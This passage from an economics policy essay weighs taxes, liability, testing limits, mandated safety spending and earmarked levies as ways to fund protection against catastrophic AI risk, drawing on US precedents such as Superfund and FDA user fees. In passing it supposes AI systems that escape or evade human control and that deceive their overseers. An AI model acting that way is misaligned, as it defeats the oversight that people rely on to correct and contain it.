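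The main attraction of bounties is that the government wouldn't need to find violations itself. It would still have to define them, and Extinction Bounties suggests leaving the exact definition "a little fuzzy". That is dangerous when a single violation can bankrupt someone, because careful researchers would avoid harmless work that might be judged a violation. Staff might also stop writing down safety concerns if a colleague could use the record to claim a bounty. And since the informer keeps the fine, none of it pays for protective work.

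### Testing before release

The direct alternative to a tax is for a regulator to decide which systems companies may release. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) compares the two in a model with one developer and two periods. The harm that an AI system does to outsiders grows with the number of users, and nobody knows how large it will be. In the first period, the developer can release the system to everyone or test it on a limited group. A larger test is more likely to reveal the harm but exposes more people to it. In the second period, the developer can release the system widely or withdraw it.

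The developer is more optimistic about the risk than everyone else, and the regulator doesn't know by how much. A tax charged after the harm would work perfectly if the developer and the regulator agreed about the risk, but it fails when they disagree, because a developer who believes the system is harmless expects to pay nothing.

A tax charged beforehand, based on the regulator's estimate, avoids this problem but creates another. Optimistic developers expect good results, so they value a test more highly and run it on too many people. The regulator could correct for this by charging optimists more, but then every developer would pretend to be a pessimist.

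Guerreiro and colleagues find that direct limits solve the problem. The regulator caps the number of people in the test, and every developer tests on exactly that number because each would otherwise have chosen at least that many. The regulator then uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. This works even when the developer cannot pay for all the harm.

In the model, the advantage over a tax applies only to the size of the test, which requires a limit. In the second period, a tax does just as well, because the regulator can charge nothing for a beneficial system and take all the revenue from a harmful one, which amounts to approving or banning it. The result also depends on details of the model. In an earlier version, Guerreiro and colleagues found that testing and approval were not enough on their own, and that testing combined with liability came close to the best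 outcome.

A company may restrict a release without a regulator requiring it. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's limited release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, which was meant to reveal risks before wider use. But a small test is safe only if the harm depends on the number of users. A single user could cause great harm with a system that can help design a virus, and a system that can escape control may escape before it has any users. When release cannot be reversed, the rule in their economic model is simpler, and a system should be allowed only if its benefits exceed its expected harm. A regulator applying that rule needs the same estimate of harm that a tax authority would need to set a tax.

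### Slowing the spread of a technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how quickly an economy should adopt a technology that might prove disastrous. In the model, each industry can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. If a disaster happens, some industries will be unable to switch back. The longer the technology goes without a disaster, the more confident everyone can be that it is safe.

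It is therefore best to adopt the technology gradually, starting where it could do least damage. In the main example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is disastrous, the disaster would take 20 years on average to appear, and half the industries using the technology would be unable to stop. If the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, against 2 per cent for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, full adoption should take almost 60. Adoption should be slower when growth is faster because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because the benefits are so large that a short delay reduces them relatively little.

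Companies switch too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman calculate a tax on each industry's use of the technology that would correct this:

τ = μλη(δ − γ)Q / (ρ − g)

Here μ is the current probability that the technology is disastrous, λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive, and η is the chance that the industry could not switch back. The damage to society is δ and the part that companies bear is γ, both as multiples of the technology's productivity, Q. The discount rate is ρ and the technology's growth rate is g.

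Suppose the damage in one industry would be four times its output, and companies would bear half of it. With the numbers above and the paper's discount rate of 4 per cent, the tax would start at 71 per cent of the industry's output if the technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, the tax would be five times the industry's output, which no company would pay, so it would again amount to a ban.

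A single tax rate for all industries may not work, because it delays every industry without changing which ones adopt the technology first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. Under any uniform rate, those companies would be among the first to adopt the technology. A temporary ban on the most dangerous uses would delay them, and Acemoglu and Lensman find that combining a ban with a tax works better than either alone.

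The model only partly applies to existential risk. In it, society survives the disaster and then gives up the technology wherever it can, which would be impossible after extinction. People in the model also learn about the danger as time passes, however little they use the technology. Delay is less useful if they can learn only by building more powerful systems.

### When a limit beats a price

In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out when a government should set a price for a harmful activity and when it should limit the quantity. The government does not know exactly how much the activity is worth to companies. If it sets a price, it may get the wrong quantity. If it sets a limit, it may stop something valuable. In the simplest version, the average advantage of a price over a limit is

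σ²(b − h) / 2b²

where σ² measures how uncertain the government is about what the activity is worth to companies. As the activity increases, b is how quickly its value to companies falls, and h is how quickly the harm from each extra unit rises. A price is better when b is larger than h, and a limit is better when h is larger.

Suppose inspectors can check ten large training runs a year. Each of those runs causes $1 billion of expected harm, but each run after the tenth goes unchecked and causes $100 billion. The government believes the first run is worth $5.9 billion to companies, the second $5.8 billion, and so on down to $5 billion for the tenth, so it sets a tax of $5 billion per run and expects ten runs. If every run is worth $1 billion more than the government believed, companies carry out 20. A limit of ten would have prevented the extra ten runs, which cause $1 trillion of expected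 harm and are worth only about $55 billion to companies.

If each run did $5 billion of harm regardless of how many runs there were, a tax of $5 billion per run would be exactly right, even if the government knew nothing about the companies' profits.

The choice between a tax and a limit depends on whether the next training run is much more dangerous than the last, not just on how severe and irreversible extinction would be. If every run adds the same small risk, the expected harm rises steadily and a tax works well. A limit is better if the danger jumps at some level of capability, for example when a system becomes able to evade human control. Nobody knows where that level is, so the expected harm is spread over a range of capability levels and the case for a limit is less clear.

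Weitzman's result also doesn't resolve the disagreement about probabilities. A government that doesn't know whether a run adds a risk of one in a million or one in 10,000 will set the wrong limit as easily as the wrong tax.

Irreversibility strengthens the case for going slowly. A government that sets a pollution tax too low can raise it the following year, but it may not get a second chance with a technology that could kill everyone. For this reason, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) argues for limits on how fast a company may develop a technology, adjusted as evidence comes in. Holding back today preserves the option of stopping later. In the paper's model, such limits work regardless of the company's preferences or how it learns about the danger. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) combines a fixed tax on risky research with a strict limit on how much experimentation a company may do.

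Limits based on a model's size go out of date as methods improve, however, just as tax thresholds do.

### Required safety spending

A government could also require companies to do the protective work themselves. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other prominent AI researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. The call had no legal force, and in October 2025 Friedman wrote that the leading developers "continue to underinvest in safety".

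If developers were required to spend a third of their research budgets on safety, one with a budget of $9 billion would have to spend $3 billion. Every $2 of other research would require another $1 for safety, so if the safety work were worth nothing to the company, the rule would act like a 50 per cent tax on its other research. The money would go to people who understand the systems, without passing through a government budget.

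But the proportion would be the same for a dangerous project as for a harmless one. Companies would also have a strong incentive to count ordinary product improvements as safety research. Friedman notes that tools for controlling AI are easy to copy and therefore hard to profit from. A company might neglect such tools unless the rule also required it to publish its results, but a public fund could pay for them.

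### How the policies compare

| Policy | Acts before the harm? | Rewards safer conduct? | What must the government know? | Funds protective work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on training runs | Yes | If the rate depends on safety | The risk of each run | Yes |
| Ordinary liability | Only as a threat | Up to what the company owns | The harm, and who caused it | No |
| Punitive damages | After a smaller accident | If disasters give warnings | The risk the company took | No |
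| Shared residual liability | Only as a threat | Up to what the industry owns | The harm, and each company's riskiness | No |
| Apocalypse insurance | Yes | If the premium depends on safety | The risk of each project | No |
| Windfall clause | No | No | The company's profits | Only after success |
| Bounties | If somebody reports in time | Only by avoiding forbidden work | What to forbid | No |
| Testing and approval | Yes | Up to the standard for approval | What a safe result looks like | Only through fees |
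| Required safety spending | Yes | No | What counts as safety work | Yes, inside companies |

Requiring testing and approval is the strongest alternative to a tax. It can stop a dangerous system however much its developer is willing to pay, and it doesn't require putting a money value on a human life. But a company that meets the standard pays nothing for the remaining risk. Shavell makes the same point about safety rules in general, which can make each activity safer but still leave companies doing too much of it.

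### Does a tax sell permission to endanger people?

A tax implies that a company may endanger other people as long as it pays. Extinction Bounties argues instead that risking humanity for a research project should be a crime, even if the risk is slight. On that view, no company should be allowed to take a one-in-a-million risk of killing everyone, even if it pays $82 billion.

For small risks this seems too strict. Aircraft sometimes crash into houses whose residents never agreed to the flights, but most societies allow flying because the risk is small and the benefits are widespread. An AI project with similarly small risks and large benefits might deserve the same treatment. A company that faces no tax and no prohibition can already endanger people for free, so taxing it doesn't give it a new permission.

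The objection is much stronger when the risk is so large that few people would accept any payment for bearing it. A protection levy goes to a government instead of to the people at risk, and those in other countries might receive nothing and have no vote on the tax. A company's payment of the levy therefore cannot show that the people at risk have consented.

A tax cannot stop a company that would pay any price to be first. To address this, a government could ban projects above a certain level of risk and charge the remaining projects for the risk they pose.

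## Would the money reach protective work?

A company could pay a protection levy in full without making anyone safer, because the government might spend the money on roads or pensions. The usual safeguard is earmarking, which legally reserves a tax's revenue for one purpose. American fuel taxes, for example, go into a fund for highways.

### The case for and against earmarking

The main attraction of earmarking is steady income. An agency that depends on a yearly vote can't promise a researcher five years of work, and Faivre and Cen argue that annual funding leaves AI oversight exposed to shifting political priorities. Protection against catastrophes is especially exposed, because voters don't notice the end of a safety project the way they notice a hospital closing. Earmarking also lets companies see what they are paying for, so they can complain if they don't get it.

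Revenue from a levy on AI companies' sales may not rise and fall with the need for protective spending. If sales halved, the levy would raise half as much, although the dangerous systems the companies had already built would still exist. If sales tripled, the agency would receive three times as much, whether or not it could spend the extra money well.

A legislature can also legally cancel out a levy's benefit by cutting other funding for protective work. Suppose a safety institute gets $100 million a year from general taxation, and a new levy brings it another $100 million. If lawmakers then cut the general funding by $100 million, every dollar of the levy still goes to the institute, but its budget is the same as before. In effect, the levy has paid for whatever lawmakers did with the money they saved.

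The United States has used earmarked taxes and fees against several kinds of harm.

| Levy | Rate | Money raised | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superfund taxes | 18 cents a barrel of oil; 44 cents to $9.74 a ton of chemicals | $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025 | Cleaning up toxic sites |
| Oil spill tax | 9 cents a barrel until the end of 2025 | Helped to build a fund of $9.6 billion | Cleaning up oil spills |
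| Nuclear waste fee | 0.1 cent per kilowatt-hour until 2014 | $21.8 billion in total | A permanent waste repository |
| Vaccine tax | 75 cents a dose for each disease prevented | $131 million in fiscal 2025 | Compensating injured people |
| Drug company fees | $4.68 million for an application with clinical data, plus yearly fees | $1.43 billion in fiscal 2026 | Reviewing medicines |
| Tobacco company fees | Shares of a total set by law | $688 million in fiscal 2026 | Regulating tobacco |

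### Superfund

Superfund is the American programme for cleaning up land contaminated by toxic waste. The companies responsible pay if the government can find them and they still have money, and a trust fund pays for the other sites. According to *The Hazardous Substance Superfund Trust Fund* (Congressional Research Service, 2025), taxes on oil, chemicals and corporate income provided most of the fund's money until Congress let them expire at the end of 1995. The government had spent the last of the receipts by 2003, and general taxation then paid for most of the work. *Superfund tax shortfall* (Bogardus and Borst, 2024) describes a backlog of dozens of sites without enough money for cleanup.

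Congress voted in 2021 to revive the chemical tax at double the old rates, and in 2022 to revive the oil tax. It also let the Environmental Protection Agency spend the receipts without a yearly vote, as the EPA (2025) explains. But the taxes provided $1.2 billion for fiscal 2024, less than half the forecast. The quarterly receipts in OpenOMB's *Hazardous Substance Superfund* add up to $1.6 billion for fiscal 2025, against a forecast of almost $2.2 billion.

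Lawmakers had already used the expected money as a reason to cut other funding. Before the taxes returned, Congress gave Superfund about $1.2 billion a year. In fiscal 2024 it gave $538 million, and the taxes added $1.2 billion. The total rose by only about $540 million, so more than half of the tax money replaced old funding. A one-off $3.5 billion from general taxation, rather than the Superfund taxes, cleared the backlog. Superfund had just received that money, so the taxes may not explain the whole cut.

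Superfund taxes also do little to prevent contamination. A chemical company owes the same amount per ton however carefully it handles its waste, so its reason to be careful comes from having to pay for its own cleanups. The income is not secure either. Congress made the oil tax permanent, but a later Congress can repeal it, and *Republicans revive quest to repeal Superfund oil tax* (Borst, 2026) reports that members of both chambers have reintroduced a bill to do so.

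### Two funds that saved more than they spent

The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays immediately to clean up a spill, and the government then recovers the cost from whoever caused it. The tax that finances the fund has lapsed three times, most recently at the end of 2025, according to KPMG (2026). The latest lapse did no immediate harm because the fund had plenty of money. *The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund Tax* (2025), by the Congressional Research Service, puts the balance at $9.6 billion in 2024, when the fund earned more in interest than it spent.

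The fund works well for ordinary spills. Officials can spend up to $150 million a year without waiting for Congress to vote. But the law limits payments to $1.5 billion per spill. The Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 cost BP and the other responsible companies about $67 billion. If they had been unable to pay, the fund could have covered about 2 per cent of that.

The oil spill tax also has a gap. In 2011 the tax authorities decided that oil from oil sands was not "crude oil" and so was exempt, although the fund still pays to clean it up. A levy on "frontier AI models" could develop a similar gap as developers find new ways to build dangerous systems that fall outside the definition.

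The Nuclear Waste Fund is the clearest failure. From 1983, electricity companies paid a fee on nuclear power so that the government would build a permanent underground repository for their waste. By September 2025 they had paid $21.8 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Waste Fund (NWF) Annual Financial Report Summary*. With interest, the fund held $51.4 billion. The programme had spent $11.5 billion, mostly on a proposed site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but the government has still not built the repository.

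The Obama administration moved to end the Yucca Mountain project in 2010, and Congress has since provided no money to build it. In fiscal 2025 the fund earned about $1.9 billion, while the whole programme spent $22 million. The Department of Energy (2025) requested $12 million for the following year to oversee the fund, including guarding and maintaining the unused site.

Accounting rules made the nuclear waste fees easier to collect than to spend. Kim Cawley of the Congressional Budget Office explained in *The Federal Government's Responsibilities and Liabilities Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act* (Cawley, 2015) that the government counted the fees as income when it received them, which reduced its deficits in those years. Spending the money later requires a yearly vote and adds to the deficit like any other spending. The balance is largely a record of what the government owes itself, so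 the government would have to raise the cash again to build a repository.

The electricity companies eventually sued, and in 2013 judges ordered the government to reduce the fee to zero because it could not justify charging for waste disposal without a plan to dispose of the waste. By 2015 taxpayers had also paid the companies $5.3 billion in damages because the government had failed to collect their waste on time, but the lawsuits did not produce a repository.

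### Vaccine injuries

The vaccine tax has done most of what Congress intended. It supports a fund that compensates people injured by vaccines without requiring them to prove negligence. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) counts more than 12,000 payments since 1989, worth $4.89 billion. The fund can pay compensation without a yearly vote, and it still holds $4.66 billion.

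The programme is slow even though its fund is full. The law allows only eight officials to decide claims, and *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, reports that more than 3,400 cases were pending in September 2025. Rizek (2025), in *Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)*, gives the usual wait as two to three years. Congress must also extend the tax to each new vaccine before the fund can cover it, and has not done so for Covid-19 vaccines. Almost 11,000 people have had to claim from a separate programme instead, which has a higher standard of proof and had approved fewer than 100 of their claims by March 2026.

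In return for the tax, vaccine manufacturers gained protection from most lawsuits. Congress worried that legal costs would drive them out of the market and leave children without vaccines. AI developers might ask for a similar bargain, but the vaccine tax doesn't depend on how safe a vaccine is. If AI developers paid a flat tax and nobody could sue them, they would have less reason to be careful than they do now.

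### Fees for a regulator

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gets about half of its money from the companies it regulates. The Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026) puts the fees at $3.64 billion out of $7.07 billion for fiscal 2026. Since fiscal 2021, fee income has risen by 32 per cent and general funding by 4 per cent. PolicyRisk's *FDA's Annual Prescription Drug Fees Rise to Fund Reviews and Staffing* lists the current charge for reviewing a new medicine.

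Congress tried to stop the drug fees from replacing general funding. Under rules called "triggers", the FDA may collect and spend the fees only if general funding for drug reviews stays above a set level, which rises with inflation. *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024), by the Congressional Research Service, shows that fees nevertheless grew from 7 per cent of the programme's costs in 1993 to 75 per cent in 2023. The triggers prevent a deep cut in general funding, but they don't require it to grow as fast as the fees.

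Protecting one part of a budget can also shift cuts to another. Under the House of Representatives' proposed budget for fiscal 2026, the FDA might have to cut other work to keep spending on reviews above the required level, according to agency sources cited in Pink Sheet's *US FDA Could Miss User Fee Spending Triggers With House FY 2026*. A guaranteed budget for AI safety could likewise come at the expense of pandemic preparation.

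The tobacco fees are simpler because they pay for the FDA's entire tobacco programme and Congress doesn't have to renew them every five years, as it does the drug fees. But the total hardly changes. The programme received $682 million in fiscal 2021 and $688 million in fiscal 2026, so inflation has reduced what it can do.

### What went with success

The levies worked best when someone was waiting for the money and could insist on it. A person injured by a vaccine has a legal right to compensation, and a drug company wants a prompt decision on its new medicine. It also helped when the power to spend came with the revenue. The vaccine fund can pay claims as they are decided, and each year's FDA budget authorises the agency both to collect its fees and to spend them. By contrast, electricity companies paid for nuclear waste disposal every year while Congress decided separately whether to spend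 the money.

More money did not help when the obstacle was something other than funding, such as opposition to Yucca Mountain or the limit of eight officials for vaccine claims.

All these levies cover known, recurring or local harms. Officials can count contaminated sites and vaccine claims and compare the bills with the money available. A programme against existential risk would have no claimants, and nobody could tell from a year without a catastrophe whether the money had helped. The nuclear waste levy, which achieved the least, is the closest comparison because many of the people a repository would protect have not been born yet.

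### What a 1 per cent levy would raise

Public spending on AI safety is small. Faivre and Cen report that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's main office for testing advanced AI models, was due to receive up to $10 million in fiscal 2026. Its parent agency has asked for $73 million for AI work in fiscal 2027, including a larger programme at the center. Britain began with more, giving an initial £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute.

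In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue was running at $105 billion a year. A 1 per cent levy on that would raise $1.05 billion a year, more than 100 times the American center's maximum funding for fiscal 2026. By the end of October, Anthropic's revenue alone had reached an annual rate of $81 billion, on which it would owe $810 million. These sums leave out Google and other developers, whose AI revenue is harder to separate from the rest of their business.

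Shulman and Thornley's package includes up to $10 billion of AI research over ten years, which a levy of $1.05 billion a year would roughly match. The levy would be far too small to work as a corrective tax, which came to $82 billion for the single project in the running example.

The income would be hard to predict. At the start of 2026 the two companies' revenue was running at $30 billion a year, so the same levy would have raised $300 million. Few agencies could more than triple their spending in eight months and use the money well. Revenue could fall just as suddenly, and an agency might then have to dismiss the people it had just trained.

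### New York's charge on developers

From January 2027, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* will require large frontier AI developers to share the full cost of administering New York's new AI safety rules. A developer that doesn't pay its share may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state.

The charge applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive these companies' reports on catastrophic risks and serious incidents, and can write further rules.

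This fee pays for regulation and is much narrower than a protection levy. It funds the office but not safety research, vaccines or protective equipment, and the law doesn't reduce a company's share if its models are safer. But the law shows that a government can charge AI developers for protective work without first calculating the probability of extinction.

### Are there enough people and projects?

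If one safety researcher costs $1 million a year, including computing power and support staff, the 1 per cent levy could pay for about 1,000. A government would struggle to hire that many quickly because, as Faivre and Cen note, companies often outbid it for people with AI expertise.

If the new recruits came from the companies' own safety teams, the world would gain little extra research. The research might be more independent, since a government researcher can publish a finding that would embarrass a developer. Recruiting people who build more powerful models would add safety researchers and leave fewer people building those models, but they would probably cost the most to hire. In the longer run, the levy could pay to train new researchers, though a doctorate usually takes several years.

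Computing power is easier to buy than expertise, but some of the levy would go back to the companies that paid it. A public laboratory that studies the most capable models may have to pay their developers for access, or rent machines from cloud companies that are also taxed. A government could avoid part of this cost by requiring developers to give official testers free access.

The agency might therefore save money in its early years. Even Superfund, with more than 1,300 sites on its list, was expected to see its uncommitted balance grow from $5.5 billion to $6 billion in fiscal 2025. Saving makes sense only if the agency can spend the money later without a new vote. Otherwise the money could sit unspent, like the balance of the Nuclear Waste Fund.

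Some protective work, such as the pandemic measures in Shulman and Thornley's package, doesn't depend on scarce AI researchers. If the law reserved the whole levy for AI research, officials would have to fund weak AI projects while better measures against pandemics went unfunded. A levy that covers several existential risks avoids this, although AI companies might object to paying for protection against risks they had not created.

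### Can safety research make AI more dangerous?

Research that makes AI safer can also make it more useful, and so speed up its development. For example, researchers concerned with safety helped develop a method of training models on human ratings of their answers. The method made models better at following instructions and later helped turn them into popular commercial products.

In Leigh's terms, such research adds to both dangerous capability and defence. Suppose a project makes each new system 10 per cent less likely to cause a catastrophe, but also makes the systems so attractive that companies build 20 per cent more of them. The total risk rises by about 8 per cent, because 0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08.

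This is a good reason to choose projects carefully, but not to stop funding safety research. Companies already have commercial reasons to make their products reliable, so public money will usually add more where there is little to sell, such as preventing the theft of dangerous models, investigating accidents, and testing whether a system would deceive the people overseeing it. Even this work could help developers somewhat, since a company that trusts its safeguards may release a more powerful model. Stocks of protective equipment carry almost no such risk, because they don't help anyone make a virus.

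### Would the regulator depend on the industry?

A regulator that depends on an industry's money may become reluctant to upset that industry. The best-studied example is the fees that drug companies pay the FDA. Before Congress renews the fees every five years, the FDA and the companies negotiate targets, such as how quickly the agency will review a new medicine. Congress has generally accepted the results unchanged. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard professor who studies the FDA, told the watchdog group POGO that the system is "unique in the degree to which industry sets the terms of the agenda". A National Academies report also records discomfort among FDA staff about relying on the fees.

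Some evidence suggests that the targets have made medicines less safe. Claims Journal (2008) describes a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadlines. Withdrawals for safety reasons were 5.5 times as common among these drugs, and the most serious type of warning was 4.4 times as likely. A regulator funded by general taxation might also rush to meet a deadline, so this is evidence against tight deadlines more than against fees, although the companies got those deadlines in return for paying the fees.

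A broader comparison is less convincing. According to UConn Today's *Why is the FDA Funded in Part by the Companies It Regulates?*, the share of medicines withdrawn or given new serious warnings rose from 21 per cent before the fees began to 27 per cent afterwards. Both the medicines and the evidence companies submitted changed over that time, so the fees may explain only part of the increase.

A regulator's dependence on levy revenue could be worse in AI because there are so few large developers. Suppose four companies with equal sales pay a percentage levy that raises $100 million for their regulator. Stopping one of them from selling a dangerous system that accounts for all its revenue would cut the regulator's budget by $25 million. If more of the companies sold dangerous systems, stopping those sales would cut the budget further.

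New York's method removes much of this conflict. If lawmakers first set the regulator's budget at $100 million and then divide the bill, the three remaining companies pay about $33.3 million each and the regulator loses no income. Making the charge permanent, as Congress did with tobacco, would still be safer, because the regulator would never have to negotiate its income with the companies. A separate body could award the research money. A developer hoping for a grant would then have no reason to please the regulator, and the regulator would have no stake in keeping the levy's revenue high.

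## Would a tax slow useful innovation or move dangerous work elsewhere?

Even if a tax paid for excellent protective work, it could leave the world worse off by holding back useful inventions or pushing dangerous projects into countries with weaker rules. The risk depends partly on who ends up paying the tax.

### Who ends up paying

The incidence of a tax refers to who ends up poorer because of it, as distinct from who sends the payment. Suppose an AI developer sells a subscription for $20 a month and owes a $2 monthly tax on each subscription. If customers have no good alternative, the developer raises the price to $22 and the customers bear the whole tax. If a rival that doesn't owe the tax sells something just as good for $20, the developer can't raise its price, and the $2 has to come out of profits or wages. Staff who could easily get another job won't accept a pay cut, so shareholders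 bear the tax. But many AI researchers are shareholders too, because their employers pay them partly in shares.

A tax on revenue can fall entirely on shareholders if an extra customer costs nothing to serve. Suppose the developer has 100 million subscribers at $20 a month and loses 5 million for every dollar it adds to the price. With no cost per subscriber, $20 is the most profitable price, bringing in $2 billion a month, against $1.98 billion at $22. A 10 per cent tax takes a tenth of revenue at any price, so $20 is still the most profitable price and the shareholders pay the whole tax. Econofact's *The US* raises this possibility for companies such as Google, which can serve another user at very little cost. AI companies differ because every answer uses computing power. If each subscriber costs $10 a month to serve, the most profitable price is $25 without the tax and about $25.56 with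 it, so subscribers pay roughly a fifth of the tax.

The closest real examples are digital services taxes, which many European countries charge on the revenue that large digital companies earn from local users. Enache's *Are Digital Services Taxes a Viable Solution for the EU Budget?* reports that Apple, Amazon and Google all passed on the cost of Britain's 2 per cent tax. It also cites research by Dominika Langenmayr and Rohit Reddy Muddasani finding that European consumers bear most of the cost of such taxes. Enache wants governments to abolish these taxes, but the finding is plausible where customers have few alternatives. AI customers would probably pay part of a levy on AI sales too.

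Higher prices are a drawback of most taxes, but they can be part of the purpose of a corrective tax. A carbon tax, for example, makes petrol more expensive, so people drive less. Similarly, making AI more expensive would reduce any danger that grows with use, but it would do much less to reduce a danger that comes from training the next model.

A charge on each training run affects prices less. Once a developer has paid $1 billion for permission to train a model, its most profitable price is the same as it would have been without the charge. Shareholders therefore pay at first, which suits a corrective tax because the people who decide whether to train the model answer to them. Customers could still pay in the long run if the charge kept competitors out of the market.

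### Taxes and invention

The most thorough evidence that taxes reduce invention comes from *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century*, by Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues. They collected records of every inventor who had patented in the United States since 1920, built a database of state corporate taxes, and added existing data on state income taxes. They could then compare what happened to individual inventors and to whole states as tax rates changed.

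Akcigit and colleagues find that higher taxes reduced the number of inventions and changed where inventors worked, but did not lower the average quality of what they invented. They describe the state-level effects as large. Corporate taxes mattered most to inventors who worked for companies, which counts against a levy on AI developers.

Other findings are more reassuring. Other states gained some of what one state lost, according to an earlier abstract of the study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Taxes and innovation* (2018). A company can't avoid a national tax by moving from California to Texas, so the loss to the whole country should be smaller than the loss to a single state. Inventors also responded less to taxes where many others worked nearby, as AI researchers do around San Francisco.

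The study covers taxes on income in general, and a levy on revenue could weigh more heavily on some companies. Enache calculates that a 3 per cent tax on revenue takes 12 per cent of the profit of a company with a 25 per cent profit margin, but 60 per cent if the margin is 5 per cent. At 1 per cent, the levy would take 4 per cent of the first company's profit and 20 per cent of the second's. New companies often have thin margins or none, so the levy could protect established developers from challengers. That might leave fewer companies racing to build more powerful systems, but also give the leaders more power.

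Counting inventions also gives a safer battery and a more dangerous virus the same weight. If a levy stops a project whose expected harm exceeds its benefits, the policy has succeeded. The patent evidence is a reason to worry that a badly aimed levy would also stop harmless projects.

Bunn and Muresiano (2026), in *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, make the general case against special taxes on AI. They work for the Tax Foundation, an American think tank, and favour simple rules, low rates and broad tax bases. A tax on one product encourages people to switch to something else, while a small tax on nearly everything leaves little to switch to. They point out that the United States once relied on tariffs and taxes on particular goods because officials could collect money at ports and distilleries more easily than from every citizen. Technology later made it practical to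 tax income and consumption broadly, and Bunn and Muresiano think a tax on tokens or computing power would reverse that progress. If AI companies become very profitable, existing taxes on profits and capital gains will raise more money without a new tax.

Bunn and Muresiano are concerned with mass unemployment, not extinction. Their case for tax neutrality between products also assumes that the taxed product does no special harm to outsiders, which is disputed for the most dangerous AI projects. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out a corrective tax, but it is much stronger against a levy meant only to raise money. A 1 per cent levy on OpenAI and Anthropic would raise $1.05 billion, less than 0.004 per cent of American GDP, and a government could collect that much from general taxation with little noticeable effect on taxpayers.

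### When slower growth makes the world less safe

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) explains why a tax that slowed all new technology could increase existential risk. If the world already has some dangerous technology, halting progress isn't safe, because the danger continues every year until somebody invents a defence.

Suppose the world faces a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year for 50 years. It then develops a more dangerous technology, which raises the risk to 0.3 per cent a year for another 50 years, until new defences remove the danger completely. The total risk over the century is about 18 per cent. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the total risk depends on the speed of progress.

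| What happens | Years at 0.1% | Years at 0.3% | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress continues as before | 50 | 50 | 18% |
| All technology develops twice as fast | 25 | 25 | 10% |
| All technology develops a fifth more slowly | 62.5 | 62.5 | 22% |
| All technology stops for 1,000 years | 1,000 | 0 | 63% |
| The danger comes 10 years later and the defences 10 years sooner | 60 | 30 | 14% |

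Doubling the speed of everything, including both dangerous and protective technologies, brings the dangerous period forward but shortens it, so total risk falls by nearly half. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this a "sector-neutral" acceleration in an earlier version of the paper.

Growth can also lower the risk by making people richer. Pollution often rises when a country industrialises and then falls once its people can afford to care about clean air, a pattern that economists call an environmental Kuznets curve. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that existential risk could follow a similar curve. As *The Economics of p(doom)* restates their model, the risk at any moment is

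m = m̃ × C^ε × x^β

Here C is consumption and x is the share of output that people consume rather than give up for safety. The constant m̃ sets the general level of risk, and ε and β determine how strongly the risk responds to C and x.

Suppose ε is 1 and β is 2, and people at first consume everything they produce. If output doubles and they still consume all of it, the risk doubles. If they give up a quarter of the doubled output, they still consume 50 per cent more than before, and the risk falls by about 16 per cent. A society that hadn't grown could also give up a quarter of its output, but its people would consume 25 per cent less than before and be much less willing to do it. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this idea a "pivot to safety". Faster growth makes each year more dangerous at first, but it may bring the pivot sooner.

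But growth only makes a protection levy easier to afford and doesn't replace it. The pivot still has to take some form, and a levy is one option. The model assumes a planner who gives up consumption for safety whenever that is worthwhile, whereas a real government may do nothing. *The Economics of p(doom)* adds that advanced AI might acquire fixed goals before people realise how dangerous it is, in which case the money for safety would come too late.

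In some cases, going slower is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner separately consider "transition risk", which comes from developing a new technology rather than from living with it. An example is the risk of switching on the first AI system that could escape human control. If that step carries a 5 per cent risk whenever it happens, speed makes no difference. But if a hurried developer skips tests and the risk rises to 8 per cent, a delay is worthwhile. AI seems to involve more transition risk than nuclear weapons do, since it could cause harm without anyone launching an attack.

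Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate which minimises total risk is usually above zero and could easily be high. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer until it reaches that rate, after which they have to choose between more wealth and more safety. The result is a good argument against stagnation, but it doesn't show that AI companies are going too slowly. A technology that improves much faster than its safeguards could well be advancing faster than the safest rate.

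A well-designed levy would charge for dangerous capability and spend the money on defence, so it wouldn't be sector-neutral. The last row of the table shows this case. Total risk falls from 18 to 14 per cent, although the world reaches the dangerous technology later. A tax on all high-technology businesses would be closer to the third row, because it would also slow the makers of vaccines and pathogen detectors. The same inventors can often work on either dangerous or defensive technology. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes a 2016 model by Charles Jones in which ordinary innovation isn't harmful in itself but competes with safety for inventors. Taxing innovation and funding safety would move some inventors into safety work.

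### Profits that move on paper

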